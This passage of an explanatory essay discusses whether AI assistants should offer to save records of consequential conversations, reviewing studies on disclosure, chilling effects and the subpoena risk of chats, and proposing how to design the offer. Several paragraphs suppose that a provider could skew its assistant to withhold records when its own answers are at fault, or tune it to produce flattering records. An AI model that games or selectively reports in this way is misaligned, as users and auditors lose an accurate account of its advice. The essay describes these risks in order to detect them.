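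*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with the help of a program that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate program made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins cites earlier work in which accountability reduced some biases, but thinks it is unclear whether those findings apply to modern technology.

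Saving a file is a weaker push than any used in these experiments, because the user may never show it to anyone, so its effect on care is likely to be small. A reminder in the offer to read the hotel's page would probably do the traveller more good than the file itself. Researchers could easily test this by repeating Kim and colleagues' quiz, in which half of the assistant's answers were wrong, and showing some participants an offer to save each answer.

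### Would people stop asking frank questions?

In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 32% of those who use AI had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. If a visible record made users withhold such things, they would get worse advice because the assistant would have less information.

The best causal evidence concerns internet use in general. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles on sensitive topics over six weeks. A random 70% of the articles also described how companies or governments collect people's data. For example, a control article might cover a new abortion ban, while the other version covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban. After reading about data collection, people were 0.17 points less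 comfortable sharing opinions on the topic, on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information about it fell by 13%, and the odds that they would disclose something personal fell by 23%.

These effects were small and came mainly from the latest reminder. People who saw more reminders over the six weeks were less comfortable searching, but not clearly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal details. This matters for an offer to help keep records, because a warning about courts in the middle of a conversation is a reminder of this kind.

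Larger events have changed what people do. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney's introduction to a book on chilling effects, describes a study in which he found that people read less about sensitive subjects on Wikipedia after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies in 2013. But Festic and colleagues also list an experiment with 500 Austrian students in which teaching them about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour.

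Studies of chatbots are closer to the question but harder to interpret. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot that introduced itself either as a companion that would remember them or as a stranger that would not. When the chatbot asked about loneliness and lost relationships, people were more comfortable with the stranger (5.98 out of 7, against 5.54 for the companion), though the gap was not significant if they had talked about their hobbies the day before. There is no good evidence that memory made people less frank, since the two groups did not differ significantly in how honest they said they were or how much they wrote.

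The researchers stored what people typed in both groups, including the group that believed the chatbot would forget, but did not read it. Users of real assistants cannot check a promise to forget what they type either.

Some people already withhold sensitive information from chatbots. Participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, often found chatbots safer than people who might judge them, but several would not reveal their identity to a chatbot, and one participant would not share health information. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who asked about sexual and reproductive health worried that a provider might flag their conversations as criminal because of where they lived or the words they used. The pregnant woman may therefore leave out the detail that a safe answer depends on.

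None of these studies tested an offer to save a record. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) came closest, testing nine other controls. The researchers asked 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support how each control would change their willingness to confide. The options to delete a conversation and to delete the whole account did best, and people who compared the two preferred to choose what to delete. A sharing control did much worse. Of those who discussed it, 35 feared that a mistake or a technical fault would make their conversations public.

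The option to refuse model training did even worse, partly because it alerted people to a use of their data that many had not considered. Honest notices can reduce trust, but hiding the risk would only delay the shock until someone read the conversation aloud in court. A provider can limit this loss of trust by making the offer after the answer, so that users are not worrying about it when they ask their question, and by placing a delete option next to it.

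### Exposure in court and false confidence

Saving a chat can add legal risk because the file can outlive the chat. If the bookkeeper had saved a similar conversation a year before the investigation and deleted the original, the police could still find the copy in her downloads folder. An offer to save a chat should therefore include a deletion date. Defenders of records argue that saving adds no legal risk, since the file contains nothing that the user did not already type and a court can order them to hand over the original. They are nearly right about the traveller, who would keep the chat anyway.

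Users may also assume that a tidy, dated file has the same protection as a lawyer's notes. Only 25% of the people in DuckDuckGo's survey knew that the authorities can subpoena AI chats. *A New Survey Highlights Risks of Using AI for Legal Advice* (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,000 chatbot users by the law firm Kolmogorov Law, in which 56% had asked a chatbot for legal advice and 50% did not know that a chat can become evidence. The surveys worded the question differently, and both sponsors have a commercial interest, since DuckDuckGo runs a private chat service and Kolmogorov Law sells legal services. But both found that many people don't know their chats can be used in legal proceedings.

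KEYT, a local broadcaster, reported that 51% in the law firm's poll said they would be much more likely to consult a human lawyer if they knew about subpoenas. People often overstate what they would do, but a warning at the right moment might send some of them to a lawyer. An offer could also make the bookkeeper feel in charge of the conversation and lead her to say more. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had more control over their data disclosed more of it.

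### What providers might do to protect themselves

Providers might make their assistants' answers vaguer if they expect those answers to end up in a claimant's file. Replying "refund rules vary, so check with the hotel" would protect the provider in court but wouldn't help a user who already found the rules confusing. No published study has tested whether record-keeping has this effect. An export button should change providers' incentives only slightly, because they already hold every conversation and face lawsuits over them. Some caution would also improve answers, as in the case of Scott Winters, who needed an assistant that was less certain his symptoms were harmless. To be useful, a warning has to tell the user what to check and why.

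The closest evidence comes from other workplaces. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. The title refers to organisations rearranging their work to produce records that somebody wants to inspect. Fifty-eight respondents agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive. Some described colleagues who took more care over customers' details.

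But 23 respondents said that employees had resisted or evaded the record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. In 47 cases, organisations also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one respondent wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". Only 18 considered reuse of the data a concern.

These are people's impressions of their own workplaces, and the survey did not cover advice. They are still a reason for caution about any law that would make providers keep advice records for years. Staff might start training the assistant to produce records that look good, and the company would have a large new archive to use for other purposes. Giving the records to users instead avoids creating that archive. It also makes such training harder to hide, because outsiders can compare what different users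 received.

The provider's conflict of interest is harder to remove. Winters's lawyers built their complaint against OpenAI from his conversations, and companies are not keen to help people sue them. A provider could offer records freely when the user's dispute is likely to be with a hotel, but seldom offer them when its own medical answers might be at fault. It could also leave out the exact model version or what the assistant's memory contributed to the answer.

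Providers do have reasons to cooperate. A signed record protects them against invented answers, and users may prefer an assistant whose maker is willing to be checked. But these reasons are weakest in the cases that matter most, so a provider's good intentions are not enough. Four rules would make cheating easier to detect:

- The conditions for an offer are public and do not depend on who might be to blame.
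- Ordinary software copies the conversation into the file, and the language model does not rewrite it.
- Every file has the same published format, with a blank marked "not supplied" where the provider withholds something.
- Outside researchers run scripted conversations, some about a hotel's mistake and some about the assistant's own, and compare how often each produces an offer.

### What agents already owe their users

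Experts have gone further for AI agents, which act as well as advise. In May 2026, researchers, companies and governments produced a new edition of the Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities first published in 2025. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask developers to build interfaces that let end users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. They also ask organisations that deploy agents to decide which consequential decisions to flag to users as they happen. They cite OpenAI's own proposal for an "action ledger" that users could audit, so at least one provider has accepted that users should be able to check an agent's actions.

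The case for keeping a record is stronger for actions than for advice. The traveller has read the answer about the 14 days, but if an agent cancelled the booking, they might not know what the agent had agreed to. An assistant that both advises and acts should put the advice and the action in one record, because a dispute may depend on whether the action followed from the advice.

Bengio and colleagues also describe two problems that apply to advice records. Logs attract attackers because they contain sensitive material, and people who see too many requests for confirmation start approving them without reading, which the industry calls approval fatigue. Users who saw too many offers to save a record would likewise stop reading them.

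### Designing the offer

#### What triggers it

Singapore's framework for agents, as summarised by Bengio and colleagues, calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has chosen to control. An assistant can use similar criteria to decide when to offer help with keeping a record. It should offer when a user seems about to act on an answer, as in "I'll cancel tonight, then", and the action would be hard to reverse or would affect their health, legal rights or a sum they would try to recover. For a continuing illness, where no single message marks the decision, it could offer after a third or fourth question about the same symptom.

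Important conversations are rare, so even a good detector will prompt many mistaken offers. Suppose a user has 1,000 conversations in a year, and 12 are important. The detector catches 10 of the 12 and prompts a mistaken offer in 5% of the other 988. The user sees about 59 offers, or one every six days, and only 10 are useful. If the error rate falls to 1%, the user sees about 20 offers, and half are useful. Missing a few important conversations is better than teaching people to ignore the offers, since users can still save the missed ones with the export button.

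The assistant should not offer to keep a record in a temporary chat, where the user has already chosen not to have one. It also should not offer when the user mentions a police investigation. In that case, it should tell the bookkeeper that the conversation is not confidential and that she should talk to a lawyer before typing any more. It must not suggest that she delete anything. The provider should not store the detector's result, because a label reading "possible criminal investigation" would itself be evidence that the police could ask for.

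#### What the assistant tells the user

The offer should give the most useful check first, then say what saving does, then warn about confidentiality. For the traveller, it could read:

> "If this answer is wrong, you could lose €480, so I suggest reading the hotel's cancellation page before you cancel. I can save this conversation and a copy of that page on your phone. The file would not be confidential the way a lawyer's notes are, and a court could order you to hand it over."

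The offer should stay short, though it could link to the provider's retention rules. For the pregnant woman, it would name a doctor instead of the hotel's page, tell her to seek care now if the bleeding is heavy, and mention that anyone who uses the tablet might see the file. Getting her to a doctor matters far more than the record, so the assistant must give the safety advice first, whether or not she accepts the offer.

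#### What the file contains

The file should hold everything in the traveller's good record, copied exactly. The provider should sign and date it, and the user should get a readable page and the underlying data. A space for the user to note what they decided and why would add what a transcript lacks, but the assistant should not draft the note.

Tran and colleagues asked their 300 ChatGPT users to judge hypothetical cases in which someone shared their conversations. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details made sharing more acceptable, but whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference. The export could therefore produce a second copy, with names and other personal details redacted, to show a friend or a complaints office. The complete copy has to stay unchanged, or its signature will no longer match.

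#### Where it goes

The file should go to the user's own device by default, with the option to send it to an adviser or a folder they choose. Saving should not create a web link, and the save button should be well away from the share button. In 2025, thousands of ChatGPT users learned that shared links could appear in search results.

A shared device needs another safeguard. Participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study felt that a second login step protected them as well as deletion did, but it made them less willing to use the chatbot, and some pointed out that someone in distress needs help at once. The assistant could instead ask for the account password only when somebody tries to export a conversation. The pregnant woman could then ask her question without delay, and her partner could not export the chat, though he could still read it if she left it open.

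#### How to undo it

Declining should take one tap and stop further offers in that conversation. Users should also be able to turn offers off altogether in settings. A user who accepts can delete the file like any other, and a suggested deletion date in its name will remind them to.

The provider should not be able to delete a user's saved file remotely, since it could then erase evidence against itself. It should also not keep a list of what each user has saved, because a partner or an investigator might find the list. This means the provider cannot help users find files they have lost track of.

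The deletion screen should explain that deleting either the chat or the file leaves the other in place, and say how long the provider keeps a deleted chat. It should add that anyone who expects a lawsuit or an investigation must keep both. Some people will not believe this. About one in six of Kwesi and colleagues' participants thought no control could really protect them. An accurate account of what remains on the server is more likely to gain their trust than a promise that everything is gone.

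### Signs that the feature is failing

A provider could introduce offers with good intentions and still do harm. These would be reasons to change the feature or withdraw it:

- Users dismiss most offers within a second or two, or accept them and never open the files.
- People who have seen the offer are no more likely than others to know that a court can demand their chats, or are more likely to think the file is privileged.
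- Users mention fewer symptoms, or move their health questions to temporary chats, after the offers begin.
- People who save a record accept wrong answers more often than people who do not.
- Answers to consequential questions become vaguer, so that fewer readers can tell what to do next.
- Advisers who receive the files still have to ask for missing warnings, sources or dates.
- Scripted tests produce fewer offers when the assistant itself is at fault.
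- The files turn up more often in the hands of abusive partners, employers and prosecutors than in complaints or medical appointments.

Providers could look for some of these signs by reading more conversations, but that would make the privacy problem worse. Surveys, volunteers and test accounts would reveal most of the signs. Abuse by partners is the hardest to measure, because the people it harms have the most reason to stay silent. A provider should therefore consult organisations that support them before it launches the feature.
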